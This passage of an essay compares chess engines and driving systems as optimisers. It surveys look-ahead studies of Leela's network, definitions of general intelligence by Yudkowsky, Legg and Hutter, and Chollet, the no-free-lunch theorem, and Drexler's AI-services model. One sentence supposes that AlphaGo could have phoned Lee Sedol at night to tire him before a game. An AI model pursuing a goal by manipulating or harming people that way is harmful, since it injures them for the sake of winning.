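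The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero samples the tree instead. Its neural network gives a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result. The search visits moves with a high probability or a good forecast more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Both kinds of engine search again after the opponent replies.

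### How a driving system acts

A conventional self-driving system repeats a cycle many times a second. It first uses camera images, often with radar or laser measurements, to estimate the positions of the car, the lanes and other road users, and how fast those road users are moving. It then predicts what they will do over the next few seconds. For example, it may give one probability to a cyclist riding straight on and another to the cyclist turning across the car's path. Next, a planner chooses a path and a speed, often by generating many candidates and scoring each for safety, legality, comfort and progress. Finally, a controller sends commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes. The car and other road users have moved by then, so the cycle begins again. In some newer designs, a single neural network turns camera images into a planned path, and these stages may not exist as separate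 programs.

A planner that scores candidate paths is doing selection inside control, as a chess engine does. The last stage usually involves much less comparison. A simple lane-keeping system measures how far the car is from the centre of the lane and steers back in proportion. If each correction removes a fifth of the error, a car that starts 50 cm off centre is 40 cm off after one correction and about 5 cm off after ten. (A practical system also has to allow for the direction in which the car is pointing, or it would swing from side to side.)

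### Comparing the two tasks

| Feature | Chess | City driving |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete and fixed | Traffic laws that people sometimes break and that leave a lot to judgement |
| View of the situation | The whole board | Parked vans hide pedestrians, and nobody can see other people's intentions |
| Simulator | Exact | Approximate, because people's reactions are uncertain |
| Failure | A lost game | Possibly a death |
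| Other people | One opponent who wants you to lose | Many people with their own destinations, who mostly want to avoid a crash |
| Rare events | New positions under the same rules | New objects and new kinds of behaviour |
| Doing better than "good enough" | Wins against stronger opponents | Little benefit beyond a safe and timely arrival |

The exact simulator matters most for the choice between selection and control. A chess program can make a move in memory, evaluate the positions that follow and take the move back, much like having the teleporting device. A driving system can also simulate pulling out in front of a van, but the result depends on a guess about whether the van will slow down.

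A system can learn by trial and error when its failures do little harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from 44 million games of chess, and a loss used up only computing time. Self-driving cars can't learn by crashing in real traffic. They can crash safely in simulation, but what they learn there depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

Chess and driving both involve new situations, and almost every chess game soon reaches a position that no one has seen before. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on chess and tested it on positions very different from those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves, but it was weaker than programs that search explicitly on variants such as Chess960, which randomises the starting position of the pieces. A program that knows the exact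 rules of chess can search an unfamiliar position in the same way as a familiar one, whereas a driving system can't use the rules of the road to predict what a loose horse on a motorway will do.

The last row of the table needs qualifying, because improving beyond an ordinary standard does help in driving, mainly through fewer mistakes rather than cleverer manoeuvres. Arriving a minute earlier matters little, but a driver who handled 99.9% of junctions correctly would still make a mistake on about one in 50 trips if each trip had 20 junctions.

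In chess, it isn't always safe to pick any good move. Ruoss and colleagues built a program that gave every forced checkmate the same win percentage, 100%. When it was winning easily, it sometimes switched between winning plans, and occasionally it drew or even lost. To prevent this, they had to let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Drivers can have a similar problem when it is safe to pass an obstacle on either side but not to keep switching between them.

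### Chess without explicit search

The program with this weakness was an attempt to play strong chess without searching. Ruoss and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish to estimate the win percentage of every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one computer. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict these percentages. It had 270 million weights. To play, the program predicted the win percentage of each legal move and chose the move with the highest.

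Its Elo rating on the website Lichess was 2895 in fast games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify calling any of these networks "grandmaster-level", and prefer "master". No one has tested the networks in slow games, and the only games reported outside online play are five against a player rated 2100.

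Search still added a lot of strength in 2024. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's move-choosing network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 when the engine used 400 simulations to choose each move. By the standard rating formula, the network alone should score about 4% against the full engine.

"Without search" can mean several things. Ruoss's program evaluates about 30 candidate moves and picks the best, without exploring sequences of moves. Leela's network gives probabilities for all the moves in a single pass. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a network of this kind, designed to play strongly rather than to copy Stockfish. It found a famous long king march that Nigel Short once played. Whether such a network has learned to search internally is a separate question.

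In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead using 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied its internal values for one square from the second run into the first. Doing this to the destination square of the player's second move (the third move, counting the opponent's reply) had an unusually large effect, and could reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square would reduce it to about 37%.

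Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Removing a single number there often changed the result more than removing the other 4,095. They then trained a simple program to read the third move's destination from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. However, the researchers chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

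Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles with alternative lines and found that interfering with the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. He also found traces of the fifth move and, much more faintly, the seventh. The mechanism varied with the type of position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network and found that it processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. In one position, however, it gave a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture and only 28.8% to an immediate checkmate, which any engine searching one move ahead would have found.

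Sandmann and colleagues explain how a network can look ahead and still choose a bad move. They worked out which move Leela's network would have played at each of the successive layers that process a position. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, even though the signs of look-ahead were still there. The late layers favoured safe moves, whereas 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Changing the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of these puzzles. Explicit search also found the right moves, given enough time.

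Almost all of these studies use puzzles, but solving puzzles is different from playing well. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of Leela's network further on puzzles alone. That copy made the largest gains in puzzle-solving in their study but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength.

In some positions, the network does something that resembles search and covers more than one line of play. But nobody has shown that it systematically generates moves, evaluates them and keeps the best. So even in chess, a good move may come from Stockfish's explicit search or from a network's fixed series of calculations, in which look-ahead is only one influence.

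### Whether "optimisation" explains driving

One objection is that optimisation explains chess but only redescribes driving. In chess, the position and the rules are known, and the difficulty is choosing a move. An engine's search helps explain why it finds surprising sacrifices and plays better with more time. If a driver knew where everyone was and what they were about to do, choosing a safe path would usually be easy. If a car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, comparing another thousand paths wouldn't have helped. Stating a driver's destination may shorten a record of her trips, as the message-length test requires, but it doesn't explain how she sees a cyclist in the rain.

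Engineers could test how far this is true of a particular system by replaying its failures in simulation and giving the planner the true positions and movements of everyone else on the road. Failures that disappeared would have come from perception or prediction, and the rest from planning or control. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because what other drivers do depends partly on what the planner chooses. When a car edges into a gap, for example, the driver behind may slow down.

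Chess is also more like driving than the objection implies. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained only predicts win percentages, and the move is chosen by taking the highest of about 30 predictions. Most of its skill is therefore prediction. It could learn to predict well because Stockfish had already done the searching and could evaluate every legal move. Driving has no equivalent of Stockfish. A recording of a human driver shows what happened after she braked, but not what would have happened if she had swerved.

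Lane-keeping, and probably most uneventful driving, depends more on seeing the road and responding to it than on comparing plans. But when choosing a route, merging or overtaking, a driver has to weigh different ways of continuing. If practising chess improved a general ability to compare possible futures, we should expect the benefit in these parts of driving.

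## What makes an optimiser general

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds. Yudkowsky gives this example in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* to show that most animal brains lack generality, by which he means the power to produce a wide range of things. *General intelligence*, a wiki article, adds a human who looks at both animals and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside to strengthen it. People have no instinct for building either structure, but they can learn to build both.

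Generality in this sense is a property of performance. We can see that people build more kinds of things than beavers without knowing whether the human brain uses one process or many to build them.

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires efficiency as well as breadth. The cross-domain requirement separates people from beavers, but natural selection also meets it, having produced both the bee and the beaver. The efficiency requirement separates people from natural selection, which is far too slow and wasteful to qualify.

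One person's range is also much narrower than humanity's. Yudkowsky says human skills accumulate because people pass them on through language and writing, whereas what a cat learns is lost when it dies.

*Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a 2008 essay, sets out Yudkowsky's definition. LessWrong's summary of the essay gives the alternative of dividing optimisation power by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system, instead of by resources. A beaver then gets little credit for its dam, because natural selection did most of the optimising.

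### Why Deep Blue fails the definition

LessWrong's *Intelligence*, another wiki page, applies the definition to the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov. Deep Blue was the better optimiser in chess, but Kasparov would have beaten it in almost any other domain, so the page counts him as more intelligent.

Even a variant of chess can test whether an optimiser is general. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

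A narrow program also has fewer ways of reaching its goal. *General intelligence* gives the example of AlphaGo, which could have improved its chances against Lee Sedol by phoning him in the middle of the night so that he came to the game tired. AlphaGo couldn't have come up with this plan, because it plans only in legal Go moves and can't learn about phones, people or sleep. A human driver stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can leave the car and take a train. "Cross-domain" can therefore mean doing well at separate tasks in different domains, or drawing on several domains for one task.

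It isn't always clear what counts as a separate domain. *General intelligence* describes a hypothetical sceptic who doubts that the ability to drive blue cars has much to do with the ability to drive red ones. If every paint colour were a domain, any competent driving program would be good at dozens of domains. Paint colour is easy to rule out because it changes neither the rules of the road nor the measure of success. It is harder to say whether chess with a shuffled starting position, or driving on the other side of the road, is a new domain.

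### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter avoid drawing up a list of domains by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the formal version, the agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

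Υ(π) = Σ_(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which may be any rule for choosing actions from what has happened so far |
| μ | One environment, including the rewards that define success in it |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1 |
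| K(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | The sum over all the environments in E |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 next.

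The length of a description depends on the language it is in. A programming language with a built-in chessboard allows a shorter description of chess, and one with built-in roads allows a shorter description of driving. Suppose, unrealistically, that there are only these two environments. In the first language, chess takes 3 bits and driving 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In the second language, the lengths are swapped. A specialist earns a reward of 0.9 in chess and 0.1 in driving, while an all-rounder earns 0.4 and 0.6. In the first language, the specialist scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or 0.116.

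| Agent | Reward in chess | Reward in driving | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| All-rounder | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.069 | 0.088 |

The specialist ranks first in one language and second in the other, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can happen. Changing the language (they call it the reference machine) lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translation program can convert one language into the other. They expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but admit they have no elegant solution. Even a small difference in bits can greatly change an environment's weight, since 20 extra bits make it count about a million times less.

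Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it gets almost all of its reward from chess, which is complex enough to have a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries another at random. That program ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments, but it would play chess very badly and couldn't drive safely. Even perfect chess and perfect driving would add very little to an agent's score, so universal intelligence is a poor measure of competence in these two domains. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that humans would score highly either, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human sense organs.

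They also disagree with Yudkowsky about efficiency. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would count a machine that answered from an impossibly large table as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Their measure favours fast learners but ignores how much computation an agent uses.

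Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, can't run on any computer. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments instead, weighted by the length of the programs that generate them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue that a measure like this is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search. There is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and a problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score. An algorithm examines candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the scores it has seen to choose the next candidate. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of examinations m, and any sequence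 d of m scores:

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a obtains exactly the scores d in its first m evaluations of problem f. The sum includes every possible function from candidates to scores exactly once. So if all possible problems are equally likely, any two algorithms perform equally well on average, by any measure based on their scores.

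For example, a searcher may open two of three closed boxes and wants to find at least one prize. Each box either contains a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements, from 000 to 111. If she opens the first and second boxes, she fails only with 000 and 001. If she opens the first and third, she fails only with 000 and 010. Both methods succeed in six of the eight arrangements, as does every other method that opens two different boxes.

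Now suppose that neighbouring boxes tend to be alike, so that 010 and 101 never occur. Opening the first and third boxes succeeds in five of the remaining six arrangements, while opening the first and second succeeds in only four. On the two excluded arrangements, the first method succeeds once and the second twice, which exactly cancels the first method's advantage on the other six.

The usual reply is that the real world is structured, like the six arrangements. The next stretch of road generally resembles the last one, and most chess positions that are good for White are still good for White after a quiet move. If all possible continuations were equally likely, we couldn't use the past to predict what came next, and 58 would be as good an answer as 10. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence because they don't weight all environments equally.

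Their conclusion is right, but uneven weights aren't always enough to escape the theorem. If exactly one of the three boxes contains a prize, and each box is equally likely to hold it, only three of the eight arrangements can occur (100, 010 and 001), yet every way of opening two boxes still finds the prize two times in three. The theorem stops applying only when the weights favour some arrangements over rearrangements of the same scores. Legg and Hutter's weights do this because they favour arrangements with short descriptions, and an orderly arrangement usually has a shorter description than a scrambled one.

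The reply shows that one algorithm could be better than another across the problems people actually face, but not that such an algorithm exists or how much better it would be. Chess and driving may be structured in different ways, so a method that exploits the structure of one might be useless in the other. Each domain could also have a specialist that beats the best general method there. The theorem doesn't settle that question, because it counts only the candidates an algorithm examines, not the time it takes to choose them.

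### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. He instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, as quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The definition takes account of what a system knew at the start (its *priors*), its experience, and how far the task differs from what it practised (the *generalisation difficulty*).

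For a system that has reached a given level of skill at one task, his formula simplifies to:

learning efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Each quantity is a fraction of the information that a solution requires. Suppose three systems learn to drive equally well and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for all of them. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its score is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. Another has the same priors but needs experience of 0.5, and it scores 1. The third needs only 0.1 of experience, but its engineers built in priors of 0.5, so it also scores 1. (The full formula averages over many tasks and gives more weight to more valuable skills.)

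A beaver gets little credit for its dam by this measure, as in the summary of Yudkowsky's essay, because it is born with most of the knowledge it needs. Deep Blue also gets less credit for its chess because its chess knowledge was built in.

Chollet describes several grades of generalisation, and gives a fully self-driving car as an example of the "broad" grade, along with a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Such a car would have to handle situations its designers never foresaw, on any road where a person could drive, but all of these situations belong to a single activity. His next grade, "extreme" generalisation, requires a system to deal with entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and a perfect self-driving car might be unable to learn chess at all. Its driving wouldn't show that it learned efficiently either, since the developers might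 have used billions of kilometres of recordings and many hand-written rules.

Chollet's measure still requires someone to choose the tasks and weight them. It also differs from Yudkowsky's, because a system that learns quickly may not yet be able to do anything useful, while one that learned slowly may already excel in many domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* follows Chollet in saying that AI research has often alternated between these two ideas of intelligence, success at particular tasks and flexibility across them.

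### Are people general?

Under both of these ideas, humans are usually the standard example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues think this is a mistake. People call humans general either because an average educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly, or because humans can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The group considers both arguments circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it.

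Goldfeder and colleagues explain human abilities as specialisations for survival. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard because evolution prepared us for walking, yet chess turned out to be much easier for computers. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, since it is no longer very difficult to write a program that plays far better. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do.

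LeCun had made this argument earlier, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Hassabis, the brain is general in the way that a computer is, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this and say it would make little difference if it were true, because people's actual time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

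That is a good answer to Hassabis, but the human in the beaver example needs much less generality than Hassabis claims. *General intelligence* concedes that no agent small enough to fit in the physical universe can solve every problem. Suppose somebody scrambles a long random string with a secure one-way function and writes a tiny program that stores the original. The program can report which string produced the output, but a vastly more capable agent without access to the program probably never could. The article says it would be a fallacy to conclude from this that there is nothing remarkable about humans learning far more domains than chimpanzees do. Comparing two species doesn't require either to be perfectly general, so the comparison isn't circular.

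The Carlsen example also confuses how well people do something with how many things they can learn to do. Humans play chess badly compared with computers, but they learned chess, calculus and driving even though their ancestors needed none of these to survive. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that driving relies on eyesight and a sense of movement that evolution shaped, and that humans are bad at chess because it relies on them less. This is a reasonable explanation of why some skills come more easily than others, but people still learn the difficult ones.

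Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality takes too many resources. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and restate it in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. The theorem itself is not about energy. The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, although Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share some structure. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. That rules out a perfect score, but imperfect agents can still be compared.

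*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an older sceptical post, argues for specialists on historical grounds. Computers mastered chess without understanding, and cars could navigate cluttered roads but do little else. The post argues that anyone who in 1956 expected general intelligence to be feasible should since have become less confident. These examples are good evidence that a machine can do a particular job well without being general, but weaker evidence that general systems are infeasible, especially now that chatbots can attempt a wide variety of tasks.

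Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of general AI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They don't define "useful", so somebody has to decide which tasks matter. Their standard also covers every human task, which is close to what many people mean by general intelligence. They expect the objection that they are only arguing about a word, and reply that a misleading name for a field's goal can lead researchers to imitate humans when they could aim for something better.

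### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call it more general when the range of goals and environments is broader, but they object to ranking all intelligent systems on a single scale. Such a ranking requires dividing the possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and both choices are arbitrary. Equally plausible models will therefore give the same system very different scores for intelligence.

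The two agents that changed places when the weights changed are a small example of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same point to environments. Nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and people can't dodge a ball while hovering in mid-air. They think calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it failed in a chess tournament would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for being bad at what dolphins do.

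Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence". A strange system may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and may make errors within its best domain that few people would make. An image-recognition program that is usually reliable might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They say that one such mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on one kind of test doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence either. An IQ test may indicate broader abilities in humans but be weak evidence of them in a machine, which may have a different pattern of strengths.

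The best reply is that no single set of weights is correct, but the choice does not always matter. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in at least one, it ranks higher whatever positive weights we use. This gives a partial ordering, like the one Yudkowsky was willing to accept for efficiency.

A beaver is better than a person at some tasks, such as felling trees with its teeth. Suppose we compare them on 100 tasks, and the person is ahead on 98 and the beaver on two, all by the same margin. The beaver comes out ahead overall only if those two tasks have more than half of the total weight, and such weights would be hard to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. Their objection is much stronger when we compare a person with a chatbot, because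 each is far ahead on many tasks and reasonable weights can produce either ranking.

Evaluators can often avoid deciding how much each domain matters by reporting a separate score for each one they care about. A system that plays chess at master level and drives as safely as an experienced driver is good at both, whichever we think matters more.

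## One mechanism, one learner or many specialists

A system's chess and driving skills may share a process, a way of learning or nothing at all, and we can't tell which from its scores on the two tasks. The difference affects how its driving changes when its chess improves, and how quickly a system of that kind could become good at everything else.

### Compact and ensemble intelligence

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses what a system that met Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence would be made of. "Compact" means not composed of smaller optimisers. The compact hypothesis is that a single algorithm can work efficiently across real-world domains. The ensemble hypothesis is that a single algorithm for all these domains is hopelessly slow or doesn't exist, and that broad competence comes from combining many narrow optimisers. Each optimiser may serve several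 domains or work with others on one, and the system might also create new optimisers for new kinds of problem.

A commenter objected that this last possibility deserves its own category, because a system that can make a specialist for any task is very different from one limited to the specialists it has. Splitting the ensemble hypothesis this way leaves three accounts. On the single-mechanism account, one process, applied unchanged, produces success in every domain. On the general-learner account, one learning process builds a separate skill for each domain. On the many-specialists account, broad competence is a collection of narrow skills with little ability to go beyond them.

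The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe the general learner, and that a fixed set of specialists would be impractical because there are too many kinds of problem. Another commenter asked how a fixed set could learn anything new. The answer was that the difference is one of degree, and that a system is closer to the many-specialists end if it learns badly whenever a task is far from what it can already do. People are somewhere in between, since they can learn calculus but take years to do it.

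Defenders of human generality don't usually claim that people use one unchanging process. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis calls brains "extremely general" but accepts that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning.

### What each account predicts

Transfer is a change in performance or learning speed in one domain caused by training in another. None of the accounts predicts that everything will transfer. Part of getting better at chess is learning particular arrangements of pieces, and the commenter who proposed the three categories points out that this knowledge wouldn't help even with Go. The accounts disagree about whether the rest of the improvement transfers.

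| Account | Driving, just after chess improves | Speed of learning to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Single mechanism | Better, if the shared process improved | Faster, if learning to drive uses the same process |
| General learner | No change | Faster only if the learning process itself improved |
| Many specialists | No change, unless the two tasks share a specialist | No change, with the same exception |

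The general learner's row contains an "only if" because improving a skill is different from improving the process that makes skills. For example, when the algorithm that DeepMind adapted from Go to chess trains a network on another million games of chess, the network's weights change but the algorithm doesn't, so the next network learns its game no faster. If an engineer finds a better training algorithm, every later network benefits, but the existing ones play as they did before. The essay makes the same distinction, and predicts that better learning would mean picking up new domains more quickly, not greater accuracy in all the old ones.

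Suppose a system would need 1,000 hours of practice to drive acceptably, but learning chess first lets it learn with a fifth less practice. On its first day in a car, it drives as badly as it would have without chess, but it reaches the acceptable standard after 800 hours.

Two skills can also improve together without sharing a mechanism or a learner. If Deep Blue and a driving program ran on the same computer, a faster processor might improve both. The commenter similarly says that specialists can share a substrate, and that improving it helps all of them.

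### The argument from specialised brain regions

The author of *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* favours the ensemble hypothesis mainly because of the human brain. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The brain has separate machinery for particular tasks, such as recognising faces.
2. Practice builds more machinery of this kind, for tasks such as chess and typing.
3. So people become good at a task by developing a specialised circuit for it, not by applying a general optimiser they already had.
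4. People are our main example of efficient cross-domain optimisation.
5. If a compact optimiser were possible, we would be more likely to find one in our main example.
6. So broad competence probably comes from ensembles.

The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from brain damage. Adults who lose one region of the visual cortex may be unable to tell faces apart, a condition called prosopagnosia, but still recognise objects. Much more rarely, someone loses the ability to recognise objects but can still recognise faces. If a single mechanism recognised both faces and objects, damage to it should impair both abilities.

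The essay also relies on perceptual narrowing. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In experiments with white infants, three-month-olds recognised familiar faces from four racial groups, six-month-olds only white and Chinese faces, and nine-month-olds only white ones. The author thinks fully general machinery, even if it were general only for faces, wouldn't narrow like this. This narrowing is evidence against a single unchanging process, but much weaker evidence against a general learner, because a learner with limited capacity that sees only one kind of face would be expected to specialise in it.

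On chess, the essay only suggests that regular players may develop dedicated circuits. Those circuits might still rely heavily on abilities that players also use elsewhere, such as memory and planning. The author guesses that people have some general machinery for abstraction, planning and learning new tasks.

The main reply is plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille or processing spoken words. The essay adds, largely on hearsay, that whichever region received the optic nerve would become the visual cortex. If so, a region's speciality depends largely on its inputs, and one learning process running in many places may have produced the separate machinery. Plasticity has limits, since adults who lose the brain region used to recognise faces don't usually recover as children can.

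This reply supports the general-learner account but not the single-mechanism account, because a blind reader's visual cortex has still become specialised, though for something other than vision. The evidence from damage and plasticity fits together quite well if people acquire skills in a fairly general way but the skills themselves are separate. The author reaches nearly the same view, calling the human general optimiser a procedure for generating narrow ones, but counts it in favour of ensembles.

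Inferring what is possible in general from human brains is riskier, because evolution modifies what already exists. If our distant ancestors had ensemble brains, evolution may have had no route to a compact design, even if one would have worked better. The essay concedes this and says the weight to put on the human case depends on how good an optimiser one thinks evolution is.

The author also takes the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason for doubt, and supposes that a compact optimiser becomes more likely the more structure the world has. A commenter gave the counterexample of a flat plain with a hundred very tall, thin spikes. Someone who knew where the spikes were could exploit a great deal, but the spikes have to be found one by one, and learning about one doesn't help find the next. The commenter thought a general way of learning specialised methods might suit the real world best.

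### Whether a generalist is the best way to succeed in one domain

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that building a general intelligence and having it study a particular domain, such as chess, is a good way to succeed in that domain. The generalist might be far weaker than a specialist that took the same effort to build.

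He illustrates this with three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its scores, so one very low score greatly reduces it. If the same effort could build systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) or (100, 5, 5), their powers would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most specialised system would be the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours balance.

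The result depends on how much ability Armstrong assumed a given effort would produce. If the same effort produced (14, 14, 14), the generalist would have a power of 2,744 and beat the specialist. He also has to assume that specialists combine badly. In his example, joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. If they combined perfectly, they would make (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how much ability effort produces in reality, so the model shows only that a world in which specialists win is coherent.

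Commenters disagreed about how hard it is to combine specialists. One pointed out that a known algorithm combines several predictors' forecasts optimally. Armstrong answered that this works for predictors of the same thing. Planning an expedition like Columbus's means deciding how much time to spend courting royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and a specialist in each task can't determine how to trade one off against another.

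The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to Armstrong that people took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any species specialised for them. This needs another explanation, Wei Dai argued, if building a generalist and letting it specialise is a poor route to success. Armstrong suggested that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, especially when each generation builds on the last, and that more generality might add much less.

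Dai's argument is good evidence that generalists reach new domains first, but they don't necessarily stay ahead there. People invented chess and were its best players for centuries, until some of them built specialised programs that now beat everyone. So a generalist may be most useful for making specialists. Another commenter similarly suggested that the nearest thing to a "general intelligence module" might be a module for acquiring skills.

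### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and driving. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One of the services would be developing new services. The collection could then handle almost anything people asked for, although no single system could. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

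His main point about chess and driving is that the system that performs a task need not be the one that learns it. A person who learns to drive has both the skill and the ability to learn others. A self-driving car needs only the skill, because the fleet can send its experience, perhaps millions of miles a day, to a development system that produces the next version. If AI develops this way, the products will look like narrow specialists even though the development process behaves like a general learner. A car's inability to learn chess would then be very weak evidence about how fast the same developers could produce a chess program.

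Drexler also argues that a narrow task can draw on broad knowledge. A translation system might benefit from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, even though it only translates text.

The success of language models makes the separation into products look less natural. Commenters argued about this below *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. One asked why anyone would use a single AI to write code, run servers and predict what users will do, when these involve different knowledge and different feedback. The reply was that language models already mix all these kinds of knowledge, and that real jobs often need several at once, with no clean boundary between them. The first commenter still expected separate modules to win, because each has less to search through and can learn from less data. Developers could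 also test the modules one at a time and monitor what they send each other.

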